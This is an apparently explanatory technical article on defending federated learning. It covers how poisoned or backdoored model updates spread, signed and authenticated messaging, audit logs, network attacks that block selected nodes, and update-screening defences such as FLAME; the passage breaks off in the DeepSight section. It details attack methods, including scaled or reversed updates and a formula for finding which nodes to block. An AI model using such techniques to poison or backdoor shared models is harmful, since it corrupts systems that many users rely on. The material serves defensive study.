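# Securing federated learning by monitoring messages between nodes and validating model updates

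## How manipulated updates spread through federated training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or node, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model and sends it back out. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Google has since used it to train and launch more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which also lists production systems at Apple and Meta.

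Federated learning protects the training data by keeping it from the server, but without that data the server cannot check an update in the ordinary way, by repeating the calculation. Someone who controls a node can send an update that honest training would never have produced, and the server will mix it into the model that every node receives.

### Gradients, local training and the round

A neural network is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training compares the model's predictions with known answers and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. A training step moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

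new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. If the gradient for some parameter is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.2. In practice, a computer estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate is slightly off.

In some federated systems, nodes send the server one gradient per round. On phones, communication is slow compared with computation, so McMahan and colleagues had each node take many training steps before sending an update. This reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Their method, federated averaging, is still the usual choice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen software platforms for federated learning, all of which offer it.

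Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server picks a set of available nodes. A phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen nodes download the current shared model, known as the global model, and a training program.
3. Each node trains the model on its own data. Its update is the trained model minus the global model that it downloaded.
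4. The server collects the updates and combines them into a single one, the aggregate. It may leave out nodes that report late.
5. The server applies the aggregate to the global model, and the next round begins.

Under federated averaging the last two steps amount to one formula: the new model equals the old model plus the weighted mean of the updates. Write *w* for the model, Δₖ for the update from node *k*, *n*ₖ for the number of training examples on that node, and *n* for the total number of examples across the nodes in the round. Then:

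*w*(new) = *w*(old) + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × Δₖ

A node with twice as many examples counts twice as much.

Averaging separately trained networks does not generally produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two models performed badly when they started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging depends on this shared starting point, so the server begins every round by sending the same model to all the chosen nodes. One node's manipulation also reaches the others through this download.

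### One manipulated update among five

In a simple example, five nodes with equal amounts of data update a single parameter whose value is 5.0. Four honest nodes send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to 1.0 and would on their own raise the parameter to 6.0. The fifth node sends −10. The five updates now add up to −6.0 and their mean is −1.2, so the parameter drops to 3.8 even though four of the five nodes sent nearly identical positive updates.

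Averaging puts no limit on how far one node's update can move the combined result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum in which every node has nonzero weight, a single node that can send anything can force any result. A median limits this influence, because one extreme value among five cannot move the median outside the range of the other four.

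In the next round, the server sends out 3.8, and every participating node trains from there. If the honest updates stay at about 1.0 and the fifth node repeats its −10, the parameter falls to 2.6 and then to 1.4. Three rounds of only honest updates would have raised it to 8.0. The honest nodes followed the procedure throughout and received only the global model, as usual, from the usual server.

In practice, honest updates change in response to an attack. If an altered parameter makes predictions worse, the gradients on honest nodes will push it back, and a single bad round may do little lasting harm. A backdoor may last longer because it is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Honest data may contain no such inputs, in which case honest training does not directly correct it. Estimates of how long a backdoor lasts vary. *CRFL* (2021) analyses attackers who strike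 in one round and then train honestly, and treats the global model as altered in all later rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually disappear as later training overwrites it. Both can be true, since the parameters can remain different from what honest training alone would have produced even as the backdoor weakens. Avent and colleagues cite backdoors that survived for tens of rounds after a single attack, in a variant of federated learning that trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks.

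Manipulated updates also spread faster among nodes than among users. In the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, the model that circulates during training makes no live predictions. Users get a version that has gone through quality checks and a staged release, which leaves time to catch a bad model if the checks can detect it.

### Many phones, a few institutions, or no server

How much one node can do depends heavily on the deployment. Avent and colleagues distinguish two common kinds, with these typical figures:

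| | Many devices | A few institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 million to 10 billion phones or similar devices | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Nodes in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most of them |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, often at night | Almost always |
| Repeat participation | Usually once per model | Potentially every round |

When many devices take part, each update has little weight in the mean. If 999 honest updates average 1.0 and one node sends −10, the mean is 0.989, and the training step hardly changes. This dilution works only while updates stay moderate in size, because Blanchard and colleagues' result that a single node can move the mean to any value applies to a thousand nodes as much as to five.

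Random selection also hinders attackers. Chen and colleagues consider a system with 100 nodes, from which the server picks 10 at random each round. To have a 99% chance of getting at least four of those ten places, an attacker must control 71 nodes. The chance that a particular node is picked in each of five given rounds is one in 100,000. Much of the research assumes that attackers take part in every round and control 20% to 50% of the nodes. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that, for Gboard, which has about a billion installations, a quarter of the nodes would be 250 million phones.

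Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of compromised devices against a server that uses plain averaging. With falsified data on one device in 1,000, accuracy on a set of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. With directly manipulated updates from one device in 10,000, it fell to 73.4%. They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in realistic conditions. The two-point loss from falsified data supports that conclusion, but the ten-point loss from manipulated updates is harder to reconcile with it. That is a large loss for so few devices, even if training did not collapse as earlier work had predicted.

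When a few institutions train a model together, each can supply a large share of it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype language model built by Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three United States national laboratories. Software averages their three sets of weights and returns the result for the next pass, so if the weights count equally, each laboratory supplies a third of every new model. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) covers hospital networks in which each hospital trains locally and the company Apheris combines the parameters in a German cloud. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that manipulated updates are unlikely in such settings, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. But Avent and colleagues note that an attacker with a single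 node, who may be insignificant among phones, could have an enormous impact among institutions.

Some networks have no server. Each node trains, then averages its parameters with those of the few neighbours it is connected to. No single global model exists, although the separate copies gradually converge. A manipulated update reaches the node's neighbours first and spreads to other nodes in later rounds. Direct connections are easier to set up among institutions than among phones, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021).

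### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere as early as a node's data collection, for instance by attaching wrong labels to images, without touching the node's software. The node then trains correctly on false examples and sends a harmful update. An attacker who controls the node can also change the training itself, or discard its result and send something else. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add manipulation at the moment of sending, when an attacker who has seen other nodes' updates can make a harmful one resemble them. Chen and colleagues consider such access to honest updates unrealistic. Someone may also alter a genuine update in transit between node and server.

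All of these attacks end with a bad update arriving at the server. A defence that can handle arbitrary updates can therefore also handle false data, as Avent and colleagues observe, though it may be stricter than false data alone requires. But an attacker who controls the server can change the aggregate or the global model directly, and inspecting the nodes' updates will not reveal that.

Attackers also have different goals. Some want the model to perform badly for everyone. A backdoor attacker wants it to perform well overall, so that it passes its tests and goes into use. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present. Some backdoors need no mark. The model misclassifies all green cars, so the attacker only has to wait for one to appear. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share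 of attacker-chosen test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions self-serving nodes, which partly replace the global model to make it favour their own data.

The attacker's aim affects what a defender can learn from testing the model. General damage lowers ordinary accuracy, which anyone with suitable test data can measure, but a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with randomly selected nodes, of which attackers controlled 1% to 10%, and found that several still worked well on image and text data. On tabular data, the results varied widely between attacks, and one backdoor with a high success rate also caused ordinary accuracy to collapse, which would have made it easy to notice.

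### Byzantine nodes, Sybil nodes and honest disagreement

Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may send anything. The term covers both malicious and faulty nodes, since a stalled process or a corrupted file can produce the same bad updates as an attacker. The definition is deliberately a worst case, and Blanchard and colleagues allow their Byzantine nodes to know every other node's update and the server's combining rule, and to work together. A defence that holds under those conditions also holds against weaker attackers, provided its other assumptions are true.

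One assumption is usually a limit on the number of Byzantine nodes, but an attacker can undermine it by running many identities, called Sybil nodes. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes these nodes as all sending updates that steer the shared model towards the same harmful objective. A server that counts identities will treat one attacker's updates as broad agreement. Where anyone can join, a claim such as "fewer than a fifth of the nodes are malicious" therefore depends on how hard it is to register a new node.

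The other difficulty comes from the honest nodes. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw their examples from the same source, so that their gradients scatter around the true one and an outlier is suspicious. Federated data are rarely like that. They are heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution differs from node to node, and Avent and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

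- People write the same words with a different slant or stroke width.
- Some labels are common in one place and absent in another. Kangaroos appear in Australia and in zoos.
- The same label can look different. Parked cars have snow on them in some regions only.
- The same input can call for different answers, as when users in two regions would finish a sentence differently.
- Some nodes hold far more data than others.

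Each node's update moves the model towards that node's own data, so honest updates differ in direction as well as size. The mix of nodes also changes over time, because phones tend to qualify for training at night and each round therefore draws disproportionately from regions where it is night.

In the five-update example, the honest values lay between 0.9 and 1.1, so −10 stood out. With heterogeneous data, an honest node might well send −0.5 or 3.0. A rule has to accept such values to avoid excluding users with unusual data, but it then also accepts manipulated updates in the same range.

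### The path of an update and the places to check it

An update starts at a node, where attestation can show that the node used the agreed training software. Attestation is signed evidence from protected hardware about which program a machine ran. It does not by itself show that the training data were genuine. Between the node and the server, signatures can expose altered messages, and logs can record who sent each message.

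The server can screen each update when it arrives and remove or down-weight any that look suspicious. It can do this directly only if it can read the updates, and many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum. In those systems, any check on an individual update has to work without revealing it to the server. When the server combines the updates, it can use robust aggregation, which replaces the plain mean with a rule that limits how much a minority of participants can affect the result. Before sending out the resulting model, the server can test it on trusted data, a small clean dataset kept for this purpose, and discard the aggregate if the model fails.

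Nodes or outside auditors need to check that the server combined the updates it received and sent the same model to everyone. Sending different versions to different recipients is called equivocation. In a network without a server, each node has to check what its neighbours send. In either case, a manipulated update is easiest to stop before the next download. After that, the change is part of every participating node's starting point, and removing it means going back to an earlier model or training it away.

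## Authenticating, recording and watching the messages between nodes

An update travels from node to server through systems that neither controls, such as a home router, a mobile operator's network or a company's proxy. Someone on that path could alter the update, forge one in the node's name, resend an old one or stop it from arriving. Cryptography can expose altered, forged and resent updates but can't guarantee delivery, so operators also need records of which nodes took part and which went missing.

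### Keys and certificates

Each node has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to others. The node uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string that depends on both the key and the exact contents of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one parameter in the message has changed.

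Because a public key alone does not show who owns it, a certificate ties the key to a named node and is signed by a certificate authority that all participants trust. In NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform for federated learning, the project's administrator creates this authority and gives each participant a "startup kit" with a private key, a certificate and the authority's own certificate. The certificates expire after 360 days. NVIDIA warns that the system is only as secure as the handling of these kits, since anyone who copies one can pose as the node.

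The *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, sets out stricter certificate management for training among a few known organisations. The guide first appeared in July 2026, according to GovTech's *Credits and Version History* (2026). Every node gets its own certificate, and the operator records who owns it, when it expires and whether it is still valid. GovTech's *Appendices* add an example with two levels of certificate authority. The top authority stays offline and certifies the second, which issues the everyday certificates. If attackers break into the second authority, the operator can replace it without rebuilding everything.

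Certificates help against Sybil nodes only if someone controls who gets one. GovTech built its reference system on Flower, an open-source framework with two authentication modes, which Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes. In automatic mode, the server checks that each node holds the key it claims to hold but lets any node connect, including Sybil nodes. In managed mode, the server accepts only keys that an administrator has registered.

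### A protected exchange, step by step

With keys and certificates in place, a fully protected round could run like this:

1. The node connects to the server with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the node presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on temporary keys for encrypting messages and detecting changes to them.
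2. The server sends the global model and the round number. The node computes the model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes.
3. The node trains. It then signs a package that contains its update, its identity, the round number and the hash.
4. The server checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks that the round number is current, that the hash matches the model it sent, and that this node has not already sent an update in this round. It discards the package if any check fails.
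5. If a node leaves the project or loses control of its key, the operator revokes its certificate, and the server refuses further connections from it.

Mutual TLS matters even more in a network without a server. P2PFL's *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*, documentation for a peer-to-peer training platform, points out that each node both makes and receives connections. If only the receiving side had to present a certificate, an impostor could join by always initiating the connection. GovTech also advises against relying only on lists of approved network addresses, because an address is weaker proof of identity than a key.

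TLS protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and many organisations place a proxy in front of the server, so the connection may end at the proxy. For mutual TLS, NVIDIA tells operators to configure the proxy to pass encrypted traffic through without decrypting it. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* also describes a mode with one-way TLS and an unencrypted mode meant for servers behind a secure proxy. In the unencrypted mode, whoever controls the proxy can read and change updates. A signature over the update itself would expose such a change. It also leaves evidence that an auditor can check months later, which a TLS connection does not.

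The standard sign-in methods in FLARE and Flower identify the sender, but their signatures don't cover the contents of the update, so the connection has to protect those. A FLARE node logs in once, receives a token signed by the server, and attaches it to every message. A Flower node signs the current time.

The round number in step 3 guards against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. An update that was helpful in round 2 can do damage in round 200, when the model has nearly settled and honest updates are much smaller. The wrong round number would expose the replayed message even though its signature was still valid. Flower's signed timestamps serve a similar purpose because they soon go out of date, but they require accurate clocks. In *Supernode connection problem*, a user called stackpilot described an honest node that the server kept rejecting for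 an invalid timestamp. Flower version 1.18 tolerated a difference of five seconds, and the errors stopped once the clocks agreed.

The hash identifies the model an update was computed from, which matters because adding the update to a different model can produce a poor result. Nodes can also compare the hashes they signed to check whether the server sent them different models.

Revocation takes effect only once the server's records include it. Flower removes a node's key from the register permanently, so the node needs a new key pair to rejoin. Systems that use certificates usually publish a revocation list, and a server with an outdated copy will keep admitting a revoked node. GovTech therefore has operators try to connect with a revoked certificate and confirm that the attempt fails.

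### Signed updates can still be harmful

These checks stop people without a valid key from altering or forging an update unnoticed, but they do not show whether the update is any good. If an outsider in the earlier five-node example had changed an honest 1.0 to −10 in transit, the signature would no longer match and the server would reject the message. But if the fifth node computes −10 itself and signs it, the message passes every check. An update also passes if a node trains honestly on false data, or if an attacker signs it with a node's stolen private key.

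GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* treats these cases as separate threats. It describes TLS and restricted network paths as controls against outside attackers, and certificates as a control against unauthorised participants. For harmful updates from legitimate participants, it describes statistics on the updates and robust aggregation.

*Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses one defence against both enrolled and network attackers when adapting language models on small devices in exposed places. One attacker controls an enrolled node and sends γΔ instead of its honest update Δ, with γ below −1, which reverses and enlarges the update. Another sits on the network and changes Δ to Δ + *z*, adding a disturbance *z* of its choice. In both cases, the server filters out or shrinks abnormal updates. In tests on physical devices, the model remained useful on a set of mathematics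 problems under both attacks. This is a sensible safeguard for links without proper protection. With mutual TLS all the way to the server, though, the network attacker could not add *z* undetected, leaving only the enrolled attacker.

The software that checks identities can also have flaws. Participants download their startup kits from the FLARE Dashboard. In April 2026, *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), listed by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gave a flaw in the Dashboard a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could bypass the authorisation checks and tamper with data without logging in. A separate flaw affected FOBS, the component that unpacks messages between nodes and server. NVIDIA had chosen FOBS because a common alternative can run hidden code while unpacking a message, but according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186*, a malicious message could make FOBS do the same. Version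 2.7.2 fixed both flaws.

### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Signatures and certificates rest on public-key cryptography, which is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not named the algorithms, but they said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the United States' post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. That same week, the US National Security Agency urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed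 up the same move, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

To resist attacks by quantum computers, a federation has to replace its methods for agreeing on encryption keys and for signing. The post-quantum algorithm Kyber replaces only the key agreement, which keeps updates secret. Certificates and signed updates need a separate replacement, such as Dilithium. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, tested a system that uses Kyber and measured 18% more computation than in federated training without the security features.

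### What to record and watch

Because valid signatures do not rule out harmful updates, operators also need to be able to reconstruct what happened. GovTech's guide spreads its advice over several chapters, but the main records fit in one table:

| Record | What GovTech asks for | What it can help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The certified identity of every node in each run | Which nodes contributed to a bad model |
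| Timing | The start and end of each round, and regular signals from each node | Delayed, stalled or unreachable nodes |
| Drop-outs | Nodes that failed to finish, and the overall rate | Faults, withdrawals or blocked messages |
| Configuration | Code version, training settings and privacy settings | An unapproved or accidental change |
| Checkpoints | Where the server stored each saved model | A version to return to after an attack |
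| Update size | The amount of data that nodes send | Malformed updates or the wrong model version |

GovTech's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* advises operators to track update size because large updates are expensive. Tracking size also helps with security because updates to a model of fixed size should be about equally long unless the nodes compress them. However, size is a weak signal, since an attacker can easily change the numbers in an update without changing its length.

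Message timing and size also vary for harmless reasons. In Thermo-FL, a device that gets hot trains fewer layers of the model and sends a smaller update, and overheated processors slow down. An alarm for small or late updates would therefore flag devices that are just hot. It makes more sense to compare each node with its own history and with similar devices.

When only a few institutions take part, the operator can define normal behaviour in advance. In GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment*, each participant states when it expects to be available, how many drop-outs are tolerable and whom to contact when a round fails. Nodes open all connections themselves, so their firewalls can refuse incoming ones. GovTech's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* links each version of the model to its code, settings and participants. If someone discovers a backdoor in version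 40, the operator can look up who contributed to that version, although secure aggregation may have hidden what each participant sent.

The guide also calls for small programs that test the protections. One checks every five minutes that mutual TLS is still enforced, another checks every four hours that the revocation list is fresh, and a third checks daily for certificates about to expire. Each program sends a signal only after a successful test, and an alarm goes off if the signal stops, including when the program itself crashes.

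GovTech ranks the resulting alarms by urgency:

- If the server has accepted an unauthorised participant, staff suspend the affected run at once, preserve the logs and begin to assess whom they must notify.
- If the revocation list is out of date or the mutual TLS test has stopped running, they pause the affected work and call the person on duty.
- If a node drops out repeatedly or logs arrive late, they investigate during support hours.

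Logs are of little use if an intruder can rewrite them. FLARE writes its log to a text file, where each line holds details such as an event's identifier, time, user and action, as NVIDIA's *Auditing* shows. Someone who takes over the machine could edit this file. GovTech asks operators to keep logs that nobody can change afterwards, send copies to a separate location, and set an alarm for late copies. Flower includes audit logging only in its paid edition, according to Flower's *Configure Audit Logging*, so users of the free edition have to supply their own.

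### Blocking useful nodes

An attacker on the network can do harm just by blocking selected updates, for example by jamming a wireless signal or taking over a router. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of this kind of attack. The attacker aims to make the model fail on one kind of input while it continues to work on the rest. A government might do this to weaken a text-prediction model in a minority language.

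The attack works because only some nodes hold examples of a given kind. If their updates never arrive, the model does not learn from those examples. Encryption makes these nodes harder to find because it hides what each node sends. Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can still find them by watching the network to see which nodes take part in each round and enrolling one node of its own, which receives every new global model.

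Let *D*\* be a set of examples of the targeted kind, and let ℓ(*f*, *D*\*) be the loss of model *f* on them. After round *t*, the attacker computes how much the global model has improved on these examples:

*L*ₜ = ℓ(*f*ₜ₋₁, *D*\*) − ℓ(*f*ₜ, *D*\*)

The attacker assigns this number to every node in the round. Over many rounds, it averages each node's numbers and blocks the nodes with the highest averages. Suppose nodes A and B take part in a round that lowers the loss by 0.4. B and C then take part in a round that raises it by 0.1, and A and C take part in a round that lowers it by 0.3. The averages are 0.35 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C, so the attacker picks A, even though it never saw an individual update. If the traffic is not encrypted, the attacker can skip the averaging over groups and measure each node's trained model directly.

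In the main text experiment, 60 nodes each held 1,000 short encyclopaedia articles in fourteen categories. Only 15 nodes had articles from the target category. The server picked ten nodes at random each round. When traffic was unencrypted, the attacker had found all 15 nodes with target articles by round 20. When traffic was encrypted, the attacker had found about 10 by round 30, when the blocking began, and just under 12 by round 70.

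The table gives accuracy on one target category after 300 rounds, averaged over four runs. The attacker blocked five nodes. In some tests it also controlled five more, which trained on wrong labels and multiplied their updates by ten. The defences were clipping, which shrinks any update above a fixed length, and selecting useful nodes more often.

| | Unencrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic | Secure aggregation |
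|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Blocking, no defence | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Blocking, useful nodes selected more often | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Blocking and harmful updates, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both attacks, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both attacks, more frequent selection only | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Both attacks, both defences | 94% | 95% | 93% |

The study's best-known result, a drop in accuracy from 87% to 17%, comes from unencrypted traffic. Encryption made little difference in this experiment, since accuracy still fell to 22%. The attacker has the same information in the last two columns of the table, so the gap between 22% and 32% probably reflects variation between runs. Differences of a few points elsewhere therefore mean little.

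Ordinary testing would barely have revealed the attack. With encrypted traffic, accuracy over all fourteen categories fell only from 96% to 92%, because the target category was a small part of the test. The attack also depended on blocking the right nodes. In a shorter experiment, blocking five well-chosen nodes cut accuracy on a target category from 53% to 6%, while accuracy was 54% when five random nodes were blocked.

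Other data was much less vulnerable. With encrypted traffic, blocking five of the 15 nodes that held one handwritten digit lowered accuracy on it only from 80% to 78%. For one type of clothing, accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. But an attacker who saw only 20 of the 60 nodes reduced accuracy on another type of clothing by 44% of its original value by blocking ten nodes. The damage therefore depends on how hard the category is to learn and how many of the nodes that hold it remain unblocked.

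### How the server finds and favours useful nodes

The defence uses the same calculation as the attacker. The server keeps examples of the category it wants to protect and measures how much each node's update lowers the loss on them. It then doubles the chance of selecting the nodes with the largest average reductions and lowers the chance for all others. If it favours 15 of 60 nodes, they will fill about half of the places in each round instead of a quarter. Because the attacker blocked only some of the nodes that hold this category, the server receives updates more often from the rest.

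Without secure aggregation, the server can measure each update separately, which gives it an advantage over an attacker who sees only encrypted traffic. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the combined result and, like the attacker, has to estimate each participant's contribution to the round. Doing so still raised accuracy to 96%. The server and the attacker can both make this estimate from the list of participants and the successive global models, so the participation log needs protection from outsiders.

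Accuracy was higher with the defence than in the original, unattacked model. Severi and colleagues note that selecting useful nodes more often can help any category that few nodes hold, so some of the gain may come from this selection rather than from undoing the attack. Recovery was incomplete in harder cases. When only nine nodes held a certain digit and the traffic was unencrypted, blocking reduced accuracy from 92% to 25%, and the defence raised it to 76%.

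The server has to know which category to protect and hold suitable examples of it, which may be difficult for a minority language. It also needs updates from some of the nodes that hold such examples to reach it. When an attacker blocked all 15 of these nodes from the start, accuracy on the target fell to zero. Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new nodes with similar data when this happens. Favouring useful nodes could also help a patient attacker. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes on-off attacks, in which a node behaves well until the defence trusts it and then sends harmful updates. Here, such a node would already be taking part in more rounds when it started its attack. Clipping would limit the size of each harmful update but not how many the node sent.

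### Telling blocked nodes from ordinary drop-outs

Nodes often fail to report, for example when a phone loses its connection or a hospital server restarts, and training continues without them. In the text experiment, blocking five of 60 nodes removes on average fewer than one of the ten updates in each round. A server that monitors only the overall drop-out rate would probably detect nothing unusual.

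The blocking would show in the records of individual nodes. Over the 270 rounds after it began, the server would select each node about 45 times, and a node blocked throughout would fail every time. If honest nodes drop out independently in one round out of ten, the chance that a particular node fails five times in a row is one in 100,000. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends tracking drop-outs over time for this reason, with attention to the stages at which they most damage training, and warns that malicious nodes may drop out deliberately at those stages. Later work seems to have discussed this kind of attack without repeating Severi and colleagues' experiments.

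A node may fail every time because of an attacker, a badly configured firewall or an owner who has lost interest, and the pattern alone does not show which. When nodes belong to institutions, the operator can call the contact person and try another network route. GovTech's guide leaves the investigation of repeated drop-outs to support hours. That seems too slow if the missing nodes are the main source of some kind of data, such as a hospital that has most of the patients with a rare disease.

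When the nodes are phones, the server may have no history to examine, because a phone usually takes part only once per model. This also hinders the attacker, whose method depends on seeing the same nodes many times. Severi and colleagues describe their attack as targeting large networks of devices, but each of their 60 nodes took part about 50 times. When the nodes are institutions that all take part in every round, they receive the same average credit, so the calculation cannot distinguish them if the traffic is encrypted.

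However, an attacker may not need the calculation. The public often knows which hospital specialises in a disease, and speakers of a minority language may share a region and an internet provider. Servers that train models on phones can look for this kind of blocking by comparing drop-out rates between regions and providers, and with the usual rates at the same time of day.

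## Screening each node's updates for signs of manipulation

An update with a valid signature can still be harmful, so the server also screens the numbers in it. The server can compare each update with the others in the round or with the same node's earlier updates. Either way, it has to judge whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data.

### What the server can measure

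An update is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Some methods use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The server can also count positive and negative entries, or measure how much each layer of the network contributes to the change.

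Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each, and four nodes send these updates:

| Update | Length | Cosine similarity to A | Signs | First layer's length ÷ total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | + + | 0.6 |
| B: (30, 40) | 50 | 1 | + + | 0.6 |
| C: (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | − − | 0.6 |
| D: (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | + + | 0.8 |

Update B is update A multiplied by ten, and only its length reveals the manipulation. Update C is A reversed, which can be detected from its direction and signs but not from its length or layer statistics. Update D differs slightly from A, and none of these measurements can be used to determine whether the cause is a different dataset or a careful attacker.

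SignGuard is a defence based on sign patterns. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) explains that the sizes of honest updates vary with the data, but their signs on important parameters tend to agree. If honest updates have about 60% positive entries, an update with its signs reversed has about 40% and stands out. Reversal leaves the counts unchanged when honest updates have equal numbers of positive and negative entries, so the server also needs another measurement.

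### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine several of these measurements in a defence against backdoors. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of nodes.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering program that groups points lying close together and marks the rest as outliers. FLAME accepts only a group that contains more than half of the nodes, so there can be at most one. The server discards all nodes outside it.
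3. It finds the median length *S* of all updates, including the discarded ones, and shrinks any accepted update that is longer than *S* to that length.
4. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights, since a node could lie about how much data it has.
5. It adds a small random number to every parameter of the new model. The standard deviation of this noise is σ = λ*S*, where λ = (1/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

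The settings ε and δ come from differential privacy, a technique that uses noise to hide the influence of individual records. Smaller values mean more noise.

If five updates have lengths 4, 5, 5, 6 and 50, the median length is 5. Clipping to the median shortens the last two updates to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. As long as most nodes are honest, attackers cannot push the median above the length of the longest honest update.

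Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but the amount required may ruin the model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a system that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices, with 40 malicious nodes among 100. Noise alone eliminated the backdoor only at a noise level of σ = 0.10, where ordinary accuracy was 54%. With clustering, σ = 0.01 was enough, but accuracy was only 81%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%. The mathematical argument that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

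The main image test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and 20 of the 100 nodes were malicious. FLAME cut the attack success rate from 82% to 0%, with accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. When the backdoor used rare, atypical images, FLAME reduced its success rate from 43% to 4%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 79%.

The filter itself was much less accurate than these results suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate", but they calculate the share of removed updates that were manipulated, which is usually called precision. Precision was 22% for text from the discussion site Reddit, 24% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for device traffic, so most of the updates that FLAME removed in the first two tests had not been manipulated. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the accepted updates were manipulated, and FLAME had to counter those with clipping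 and noise.

The rule in step 2 helps explain the wasted updates. A group can qualify with just over half of the nodes, and the server then discards the updates from all other nodes, even honest ones. FLAME also depends on an honest majority. Once more than half of the nodes were malicious, the filter mostly accepted manipulated updates and the attack succeeded.

### Estimating what a node trained on

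*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid discarding honest nodes with unusual data by looking for a more specific sign of a backdoor. A backdoor usually teaches the model to give one answer to a few inputs, so a malicious node's training data tend to contain that answer very often. The network's last layer has one unit for each possible answer, and training on an example changes the unit for that example's answer most, so the repeated answer leaves a trace in this layer.

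For each output unit *i*, the server adds up the absolute changes in all its parameters and calls the total *E*ᵢ. It then computes the unit's share:

*C*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *E*ⱼ²

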